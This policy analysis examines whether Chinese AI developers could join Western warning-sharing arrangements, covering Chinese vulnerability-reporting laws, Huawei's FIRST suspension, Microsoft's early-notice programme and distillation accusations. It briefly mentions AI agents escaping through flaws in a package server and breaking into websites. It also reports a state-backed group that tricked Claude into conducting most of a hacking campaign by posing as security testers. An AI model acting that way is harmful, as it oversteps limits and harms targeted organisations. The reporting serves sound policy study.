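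A company's vulnerability report goes first to the industry ministry, which the 2021 rules require to share it with the police ministry's notification centre and with CNCERT/CC, which runs an older database called CNVD. CNVD distributes vulnerability data to partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. Its partners include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence; and the Beijing office of State Security's 13th Bureau. State Security can therefore receive a company's report without asking the company for it.

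CNNVD, the database that State Security runs itself, had 151 supporting companies in 2023, which promise to supply vulnerabilities every year in return for their status. From the minimum membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and hand over at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. These figures are not counts of actual submissions. Of the 103 companies on the industry ministry's lists, 48 also contribute to CNNVD.

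The study's evidence about access is convincing, but its evidence about use is weaker because it does not trace any vulnerability from a compulsory report to a hacking operation. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored the reports they received. They also cite Microsoft, which in 2022 saw Chinese state groups using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

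Stronger evidence dates from before 2021, though it concerns voluntary reports. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that CNNVD had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while Chinese hackers used them. State Security then wiped the database's historical data from the website.

Companies that reported flaws to the ministry may have received little information in return. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws said it heard nothing back about flaws that others had found in its products. CNVD's section on industrial control systems published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports on to makers, they would have fixed the flaws and CNVD would have published them. This evidence covers a single company and one category of product, but it suggests that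 the ministry withheld the kind of information that a warning community needs its members to share.

Later sources mostly strengthen the case that the state wants such flaws for use in attacks. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked messages in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, discussed a request to the police ministry for unknown flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. A researcher who studied the messages called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the law, the contests and private contractors together probably maintain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Other sources claim more than the evidence supports. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a US congressional commission, states as fact that State Security exploits vulnerabilities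 submitted to the government, and The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* reports that the state's hackers receive them.

China gives a defensive reason for the rules. Their stated aim in Article 7 is to make sure that providers patch flaws promptly, publish them reasonably and help users protect themselves. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows that the industry ministry presented an earlier draft, circulated in 2019, as a way to carry out the Cybersecurity Law and manage vulnerabilities better.

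Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry's platform probably does improve China's defences, because security companies that learn of a flaw early can detect attacks on it before a patch exists. The platform's mobile-app section also helps companies fix their products. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. A government that expects foreign AI to find flaws in bulk has a good defensive reason to collect them first. But Chen also runs China's foreign intelligence service, and outsiders can't see how it chooses between fixing a flaw and using it.

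### Duties that apply when the flaw is not a vulnerability

China's 2023 generative AI measures cover most jailbreaks that matter to the internet regulator. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop its model from producing it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the violation. The measures require prompt action but set no deadline in hours. They apply to services for the public in China, not to models that a company is only testing.

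So if OpenAI warned DeepSeek about a fraud gang, DeepSeek would have to tell the authorities once it found the gang using its service for crime. OpenAI might not mind, since it would probably want the police to know.

Serious cybersecurity incidents have much shorter deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration's incident-reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, sort incidents into four grades and require reports on the upper three. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, central government bodies within two, and other operators, which would normally include AI developers, within four. They must then submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The lowest reportable grade includes leaks of personal data on more than a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

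These measures fit an attack on a Chinese lab better than an accident caused by one. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American website, it is doubtful that the lab would have to report it in China, because the harm would be abroad. The lab could tell the victim, provided it left out any unpublished flaw in third-party software that the agents had used. That condition would have been an obstacle in the Hugging Face case, where the agents got out through flaws in JFrog's package server.

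Since 1 January 2025, the 国务院's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the cabinet's regulations on network data security, has shortened one of the deadlines above. A company that handles network data must report a flaw in its product or service within 24 hours of finding it if the flaw endangers national security or the public interest. An attack that could turn a widely used agent against its users might well qualify, in which case the developer would have one day to report it instead of two.

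The Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, ranks above all of these. It requires providers to fix security defects and vulnerabilities in their products and services, tell users, and report to the authorities. "Defects" and "services" are both broader than the terms of the 2021 rules, so a regulator who wanted to know about jailbreaks of a hosted chatbot could use this law without deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The amendment, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), adds an article supporting AI research and calling for more risk monitoring, but it creates no separate duty to report flaws in AI models. It also raises the highest fine for network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

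A few broader laws affect what a developer may say abroad. The Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval, and it requires a review of "important data" exports. Incident logs full of user records might need that review, but the address of an attacker's server probably wouldn't. The State Secrets Law forbids sending classified information abroad. The counter-espionage law, as amended in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase vague enough to worry companies. A Chinese lab whose new model could hack into power stations would be unwise to tell a foreign rival about it before asking an official.

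The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep secret what they learn about it. State Security could therefore ask a developer for the warnings it receives, and the developer couldn't tell the sender. There is no public evidence that this has happened to an AI developer. The law matters more for warnings about dangerous capabilities, which no reporting rule covers, than for warnings about vulnerabilities, because the government already receives that information under the 2021 rules without a special request.

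### How different are Western rules?

American law doesn't require a company to tell the government about an unfixed flaw in its product. Researchers and companies can report flaws to whomever they choose, and nearly 300 organisations, many of them product makers, assign the CVE numbers that publicly identify flaws. Senator Mark Warner proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026 to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, but it is still only a proposal.

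Some labs have also made voluntary promises. In its late 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims" to tell the authorities when a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to the public, and the institute found no such promise from OpenAI or Meta. These promises concern capabilities, and in that area the American labs have publicly promised their government more than Chinese developers have promised theirs.

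Europe's reporting rules are closer to China's. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report an actively exploited vulnerability to the authorities within 24 hours, and signatories of the EU's AI code must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days. While the Act was going through Parliament, dozens of security experts warned that governments could use a collection of unpatched flaws for spying, which is the same complaint Americans make about China. But the European duty begins only when an attacker is already using the flaw, so at least one criminal or spy knows about it before the state does, whereas the Chinese duty begins when the provider learns of the flaw, which may be when only its finder knows. Concern about such early reporting led Microsoft to change its early-warning programme in 2025.

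The White House now demands immediate notice of AI incidents, so Chinese and American developers differ less than they did in how far their governments compel them to report. A defence official runs the American process, so a Chinese developer that sent an American lab a confidential account of an accident would have to expect that the Pentagon might read it.

American intelligence agencies also want unknown flaws. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges the United States to strengthen its own supply of exploits. American agencies find flaws themselves or buy them, and an interagency process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, decides which ones to disclose to the makers. The process has exceptions and its deliberations are secret, but China has published nothing comparable. More importantly, no American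 law automatically sends a company's unfixed flaws to agencies that hack. This difference and China's early deadline make a Chinese member a riskier recipient of working attacks than, say, Mistral.

American policy has also reduced the flow of warnings from China. *Dragon Tails*, an earlier Atlantic Council study cited by Cary and Del Rosso, found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the United States put them on the Entity List. Some members of the present circle may already have to report to Beijing. The 2021 rules apply to foreign companies that do business in China, and Cary and Del Rosso found several such companies on the lists of those complying. Microsoft sells software there, and Amazon offers its cloud through local partners, so some of their products probably fall under the same two-day rule.

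American and Chinese companies also differ in how they can respond to a government order they dislike. In the United States a company can go to court, as an Anthropic customer did over the June export order. Yahoo challenged a secret surveillance order in 2008, although it lost. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, but a technology firm that sued the security ministries would risk far more than the fine. When the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud over Log4j, the company promised to do better and did not publicly contest the decision.

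## What happened when Chinese companies joined international security-warning programmes?

Chinese companies have belonged to Western-run security programmes since at least 2010, so there is some evidence of what happens when they receive warnings. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export law, without accusing its staff of mishandling anything. Microsoft tells security firms about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes. It expelled one Chinese firm for a leak in 2012, and in 2025 it reduced what it tells other Chinese firms after a suspected leak that nobody has publicly proved. Much of the other cooperation continued.

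### How Huawei lost its place in FIRST

Huawei's product security team receives reports of flaws in the company's equipment and coordinates repairs. Huawei says the team joined FIRST in 2010. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Berkeley Lab's *Huawei communication*, a notice about the decision, says the government listed Huawei because it had determined that the company was acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The listing covered the whole company and many foreign affiliates, so it also covered the product security team.

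Commerce soon issued a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei, including those of rural American phone companies, and FIRST kept Huawei as a member over the summer. Commerce changed the rules in August. FIRST, an American non-profit bound by US law, took legal advice and suspended Huawei's team. Trusted Introducer dates the end of Huawei's membership to 2 September 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story about two weeks later. According to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, a memo to members gave the legal advice as the reason. Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019) adds that some of the information members shared could have fallen under the US ban.

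Huawei lost access to FIRST's special interest groups, where members discuss threats and vulnerabilities in confidence. It also lost an automated platform for exchanging data on malware, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. The suspension could have made it harder for Huawei to fix holes in its own systems, and Udemans, writing for TechNode, thought it could put a vast number of Huawei's customers at risk.

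FIRST said it regretted the suspension. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that everyone should "work to limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders", and that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part in the forum. FIRST also called for responders to be free to cooperate even when their countries impose sanctions on each other. It said it would work with Huawei and the US agency BIS to address any concerns about Huawei's participation, but no public result seems to have followed. The next February, FIRST's chair, Droz (2020), still described the forum as aiming to be inclusive.

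Two other kinds of organisation got relief from the same problem. The engineering association IEEE had barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but let them back by early June 2019 after the US government confirmed that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. In June 2020, after requests from across the private sector, BIS allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei for international standards work without a licence, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). Journals could rely on the rule that published information is free to export, and standards work had a large industry behind it, but a confidential security forum had neither advantage.

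Commerce still allowed some warnings to Huawei. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) replaced Huawei's temporary licence with a more limited authorisation. This lets companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its own products, for research needed to keep existing networks and equipment reliable. An American engineer could therefore warn Huawei about a flaw in a Huawei router. The authorisation does not obviously cover flaws in other companies' products, which FIRST's members also discuss. Zhipu's entry on the Entity List does not include even this limited exception.

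Huawei's suspension from FIRST was supposed to be temporary, but it has probably lasted more than seven years. Trusted Introducer's entry, last updated on 23 August 2026, still lists Huawei as outside FIRST. A third-party directory, Ransomware.live, suggests Huawei may have returned. In March 2026 its *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* listed Huawei only under TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, but in July its longer list, *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, put Huawei under FIRST. An unannounced return is possible but seems less likely, because Trusted Introducer's entry is more recent and FIRST did not report a return in its news between late May and mid-November.

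Huawei has looked for other partners in the meantime. In 2021 it became the first company of its kind to join the response network of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, with sponsors from the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*. In Europe, Trusted Introducer lists Huawei's team but declined to accredit it in August 2020 and again in December 2024, the second time after more than fourteen months as a candidate. The directory gives no reason, so it is unclear whether members distrusted Huawei, worried about American law or found something missing from its application.

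FIRST also suspended the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Kaspersky (2022) complained that the decision called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. The two cases suggest that good conduct may not be enough for a prospective Chinese member to keep its place if relations between governments get worse.

### The Chinese teams that remain

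Apart from Huawei's, seven mainland Chinese teams appear under FIRST in both of Ransomware.live's lists for 2026. They belong to Alibaba, Tencent Cloud, China Mobile, the telecoms company ZTE, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and CNCERT/CC, China's national response centre. Hong Kong has two more, according to Ransomware.live's *16 CSIRTs / CERTs in Hong Kong*.

It is surprising to find Hikvision and Dahua in the directory. Dewar and Templeton explain in *The impact of regulatory frameworks on the global digital communications industry* that a 2018 law bars the US government from buying equipment from five companies, including these two, Huawei and ZTE. That ban doesn't stop anyone from sending a warning. But the US Commerce Department also put Hikvision and Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019, weeks after FIRST suspended Huawei for being on it. If the directory is right, FIRST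 has treated companies on the same list differently.

FIRST does not seem to have explained why. Its lawyers may have become less worried, or the two teams may take part only in activities that involve no controlled technology. Being on the Entity List may therefore not automatically rule out membership. A community considering Zhipu for membership would need its own legal advice about what it shares and how, and that advice could differ from what FIRST heard in 2019.

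Alibaba and Tencent are also two of the nine leading Chinese AI developers. Their FIRST teams handle ordinary computer security, and a warning about Qwen might have to pass through several departments before it reached anyone who could change the model. Still, an American company that urgently needs to warn Alibaba has a contact there who is used to receiving such messages. Google and Apple are also FIRST members. FIRST has announced a free technical meeting in Amsterdam in March 2027, with subjects including prompt injection and model poisoning. Chinese and American responders can discuss AI flaws there in general terms without anyone founding a new body.

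FIRST has grown without Huawei, from 492 teams in 92 countries when it suspended the company to 830 teams in 113 countries by December 2025, according to Knowles (2025), in *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*.

### Microsoft's early notices

Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, and customers may take days or weeks to install it. The Microsoft Active Protections Program therefore gives security firms details of the flaws in advance, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the fixes come out. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not sell attack tools. They must also tell Microsoft if they are required to report vulnerabilities to anyone else.

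The first known leak by a Chinese partner involved a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Microsoft released the fix on 13 March 2012. Two days later it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines, though not to take them over. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code's details appeared to match what the company had sent its partners.

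People initially speculated that the leak came from Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, or from HP's Zero Day Initiative, which had bought it from him. Both denied leaking it. On 3 May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, and removed it from the programme. Microsoft expelled DPTech for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Burt (2012) reported in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* that the code had ended up on a Chinese-language forum.

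Microsoft's investigation confirmed the leak and identified DPTech as the company responsible. At the time, Microsoft would not say how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. An employee may have been careless or posted the code deliberately. No public evidence points to the Chinese government, and the 2021 vulnerability rules cannot explain a leak that happened nine years earlier. Microsoft treated the leak as one company's breach of contract and still let other Chinese firms take part. About a dozen were in the programme in 2025.

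The 2025 case was more serious, but the evidence is weaker. It involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In May, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated a flaw in it at Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers pass the winning attacks to the products' makers. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft dated the first attacks to 7 July and released fixes the next day, but they did not fully correct the flaw.

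Microsoft and others blamed Beijing for at least some of the attacks. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that several cybersecurity experts suspected a partner had leaked the early notices. Their suspicion is reasonable because attackers who struck on 7 July could not have learned of the flaw by studying a fix released on 8 July. But the attackers might have found it themselves, as Khoa had, or heard about it some other way after the contest.

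The three notices went out fourteen days, five days and one day before the fixes. The last two intervals match the lead times that Microsoft now gives different tiers of partners, so some firms probably heard much earlier than others. A firm that first heard on 24 June had two weeks to leak something useful. If it first heard on 7 July, attackers would have had only hours to turn its information into a working attack. Microsoft has not said which Chinese firms received which notice. It named a leaker in 2012 but does not seem to have done so this time.

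Microsoft changed the programme anyway. Its spokesman David Cuddy said the new limits apply to partners in countries where "they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). These partners would no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reported that they would instead get a general written description when the fixes came out. The current rules are slightly more generous. The table summarises the tiers Microsoft now describes.

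| Tier | Notice before the monthly fixes | Open to firms that must report vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Six hours | Yes, with general information and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | Five days | No |
| Validate | By invitation, for partners who help test Microsoft's guidance | No |

Six hours may be enough to write a simple detection rule from a good description, but it leaves little time to test the rule. Chinese customers of these security firms, many of whom use Windows, are therefore likely to get worse protection in the first hours after a fix appears. A Chinese partner can't earn earlier notice through years of good behaviour, because the limit depends on its country's law. Microsoft punished DPTech for something it had done, but about a dozen firms lost access in 2025 because of what their government might require of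 them.

It is debatable whether the Chinese government requires companies to report such flaws. Read literally, the 2021 rules only encourage a Chinese antivirus firm to report a flaw in SharePoint, though the Log4j penalty gave Microsoft good reason not to rely on that reading. Microsoft may itself have to report some of its flaws to the ministry. If so, giving Chinese partners less advance notice does less to keep flaws from the Chinese state than it appears to. Withholding the attack code probably does more, since a report to the ministry doesn't have to include it.

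### Cooperation that lasted

CNCERT/CC is both a member of FIRST and one of the bodies that receive vulnerability reports under the 2021 rules. In its profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*, it says it had partnerships with 274 teams in 81 countries and regions as of 2021. That count doesn't show how often the partners write or how quickly CNCERT/CC answers. The centre also helped found APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association of response teams, which was due to hold its annual meeting jointly with a FIRST symposium in Busan in November 2026.

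Contacts like these probably survive because much of the daily work requires little secrecy. If criminals run a fake bank website from a server in Shanghai, a foreign response team can ask CNCERT/CC to have it shut down. The request contains the server's address and perhaps a screenshot, neither of which would help a Chinese official break into the bank. Warnings between AI companies about fraud gangs or stolen accounts would also require little secrecy.

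Chinese researchers have also long reported flaws to foreign companies. They regularly competed at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024) charts their teams and their share of the prize money from 2014 to 2017. In 2018 the Chinese authorities stopped them from travelling to such contests. The Tianfu Cup gave them an alternative at home, but its findings may have reached the police ministry. The makers of Western products thus lost a public source of reports three years before the vulnerability rules took effect.

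There are few good figures on reports to foreign vendors before and after 2021. *Dragon Tails* found a drop in reporting that followed Entity List decisions. It is less clear how much the 2021 rules reduced reporting, since they still allow reports to a product's foreign maker.

AI could greatly increase the number of software flaws that have to be reported across the border in this way. In June 2026 FIRST raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 newly catalogued vulnerabilities, partly because AI tools were finding more. Zhipu alone lists more than 2,300 that it has not yet made public. Many are in software that Western companies depend on. If Chinese companies report those flaws to the software's makers, the West benefits greatly from a channel that already exists and that both countries' laws mostly permit.

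### How far this applies to AI developers

Microsoft's compromise works because it knows when it will publish a fix, so it can give a less trusted partner six hours' notice and accept the small risk. AI developers have no monthly schedule, and some jailbreaks have no complete fix. But a company that runs its own model can add a filter for every user at once, while Microsoft has to wait for customers to install an update. OpenAI, for example, could protect ChatGPT and then warn Alibaba the same afternoon.

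But the attack might also work on Claude, Gemini and a dozen products built on open-weight models. Microsoft can decide alone when it is safe to discuss a flaw in SharePoint, because only Microsoft makes SharePoint. The sender of a warning about an attack that works on many models would have to ask each affected developer whether it was ready, and could never hear from everyone running downloaded weights. A delay long enough to protect everyone might make the warning useless to the Chinese recipient.

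Leaks would also be harder to prove. The code that surfaced in March 2012 resembled material that Microsoft had given its partners, which narrowed the search. A jailbreak may be only a few sentences long, and thousands of people try to write new ones every day. If a prompt Anthropic had shared with six companies turned up on a forum, one of them might have leaked it, or a stranger might have had the same idea. The small number of AI developers helps a little, because there are fewer suspects and a sender can give each one a slightly different wording. But a Chinese member would probably be the first suspect every time and would have no easy way to clear itself.

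Microsoft also gets feedback and data from its partners. Each partner must give feedback within ten days of the monthly update. Within thirty days, it must list the flaws it has protected customers against and provide data from those protections. A partner that doesn't meet the programme's minimum requirements can lose its place. Most of the benefit goes to people who use Microsoft's products, so Microsoft has a commercial reason to help even a Chinese security firm. OpenAI has much less reason to help DeepSeek, whose models compete directly with its own. OpenAI would gain if DeepSeek closed a fraud gang's accounts or fixed a model that American companies use, but DeepSeek is unlikely to send a rival monthly data on how people attack its service.

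DeepSeek could send OpenAI warnings in return, provided they were about criminals, accidents in testing or OpenAI's own models. Chinese law would stop it from privately sharing an unpublished flaw in software that neither company makes, and such flaws are a large part of what members of FIRST's closed groups exchange.

Exclusion would also do more harm in a smaller group. FIRST could lose Huawei and still have hundreds of teams, several of them Chinese. A group of frontier developers might have only one or two Chinese members, and if the US Commerce Department put them on the Entity List, the group could suddenly lose its only contacts in China. Western labs would then need another way to reach the companies most likely to have the same problems, possibly during an incident.

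## Why do the two sides suspect each other, and does it rule out warnings?

American labs and officials accuse most of the likely Chinese members of copying American models. Chinese officials and scholars suspect that Americans talk about safety in order to hold China back. Both suspicions have some basis. For now, they probably keep the accused companies from becoming full members of the Frontier Model Forum. They are also a good reason not to send those companies working attacks or test methods, but a weak one for withholding a warning that the recipient can check for itself and can't use to build a better model.

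### Copying American models

Distillation is legal, and American labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to how Chinese companies got their training material. It doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms bar customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round these limits and conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes useful training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

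On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that copying was the core of the companies' development work, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Models the agencies say it copied (examples) | Signed the Seoul commitments? |
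|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o | No |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok 4 | No |
| Alibaba | Not accused in February | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | No |
| StepFun | Not accused in February | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | No |
| Zhipu | Not accused in February | GPT-5.5 | Yes |

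The agencies accuse six of the nine leading Chinese developers, including both that signed at Seoul, but not Baidu, ByteDance or Tencent. Anthropic considers MiniMax the heaviest copier of the three developers it accused. Copying did not break MiniMax's Seoul promises, because those concern severe risks and not other companies' terms of service. But its signature is now weaker evidence that it would keep an agreement with a competitor.

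Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies, and that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the records. The agencies made at least one mistake. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it makes the details of the agencies' claims less credible.

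Independent evidence that the practice is widespread comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Work like this is fairly open and doesn't show that anyone used false accounts. A US official told Reuters that copying was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. OpenAI evidently takes it seriously, since on 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale copying, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

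If the accusations are broadly right, they are a reason not to share anything that could also be used as training data. The Forum's members may use one another's findings only for safety and security, and they have to trust each other to follow that rule. A company that opened thousands of false accounts to get around one set of terms is a poor candidate for that trust. An American lab would be unwise to send it transcripts of a model's reasoning or methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, but could safely share the address of a fraud gang's server.

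The safety argument against copying also supports giving some warnings. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. If Kimi has some of Claude's abilities and few of its protections, Moonshot has a greater need than most developers to hear how criminals are misusing such models.

### The Forum's work against copying

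Three members of the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now share information through it to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. They announced the plan on 6 April 2026, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. The Forum's published list of what members may share does not mention distillation. The closest category is threats, which includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to models.

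A Chinese developer that applied would therefore be asking to join a group that is collecting evidence against it. If Moonshot became a full member, it might see the signs the others use to recognise its accounts. If the others withheld them, Moonshot would know that they were discussing it in its absence. Neither arrangement would encourage anyone to be candid about accidents.

This is a strong argument against admitting the accused companies to the Forum as it now works, but a weaker one against exchanging warnings with them elsewhere or on a list unrelated to copying. The Forum's lawyers may want to separate warnings from evidence of copying anyway. A description of a jailbreak usually contains no customer data, but FDD points out that evidence of copying can include a lot of it, which the 2014 antitrust guidance on cybersecurity may not cover.

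### State hackers and Chinese-owned customers

The second Western grievance is against the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese government. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The hackers had persuaded it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

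Anthropic did not accuse any Chinese AI developer of involvement, so the case is not evidence that a company like Alibaba would misuse a warning. But it does complicate warnings about misuse. Suppose Anthropic closes a hacking group's accounts and wants to tell DeepSeek that the group may turn up there next. If the group works for the Chinese state, the warning could reveal to the hackers how much Anthropic knows. Anthropic took ten days to map this operation, and at the start of an investigation a lab may not know whether it is dealing with criminals or spies. A lab would be sensible to keep warnings about skilled hackers out of a Chinese channel until it has a good idea who employs them. Warnings about ordinary fraud gangs carry less of this risk.

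Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had already extended its sales ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from China or other restricted countries. Anthropic's reason was that the law in those countries can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Microsoft made a similar judgement when it reduced the information it gives Chinese security firms. An American lab that accepts this reasoning should assume that Beijing can read any warning it sends to a Chinese lab. It then has good reason not to disclose an unfixed flaw, but it may not mind Beijing learning that somebody has poisoned a public dataset.

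The ban covers the use of Claude, so it doesn't stop Anthropic from writing to a Chinese lab. But it makes it harder for a Chinese lab to warn Anthropic. China's vulnerability rules seem to let Moonshot tell Anthropic about an unpublished attack on Kimi if the attack also affects Claude. Moonshot can't easily find out whether it does without using Claude, which Anthropic forbids. If Moonshot tested the attack and reported the result, it would be admitting to unauthorized access. Anthropic would have to promise not to hold such a report against the sender, but it currently has a strong incentive to look closely at where the report came from.

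### China's reply on distillation

The Chinese commerce ministry rejected the agencies' accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI as an equal.

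Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was milder. She said she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Chinese officials conceded a little more in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

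Chinese critics also object that the Americans gave no proof and that American companies do the same thing. Chen and Li (2026) make both points in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. They quote Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He accuses Washington of tying ordinary business conduct to the Chinese government and military to justify more sanctions.

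The charge of double standards is only partly fair. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models published them for others to use, and the Forum counts distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. Using Kimi's published weights is different from opening false accounts to copy Claude. The Chinese critics' complaint about the lack of proof is stronger, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies have released enough evidence for an outsider to judge each company separately.

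An accusation of theft damages commercial trust between competitors, but it doesn't make the accuser's warning about a poisoned file any less useful. The threat of sanctions matters more, because if Washington punished the six companies, Beijing might tell them to stop all dealings with American labs, including warnings.

### Safety as a way to slow China down

Many Chinese critics see American safety policy and chip controls as parts of one policy. An analysis from Fudan University describes the Washington debate on chips as driven by the aims of keeping American technological dominance and stopping China from catching up. It treats even recent approvals of some chip sales as a compromise within that policy.

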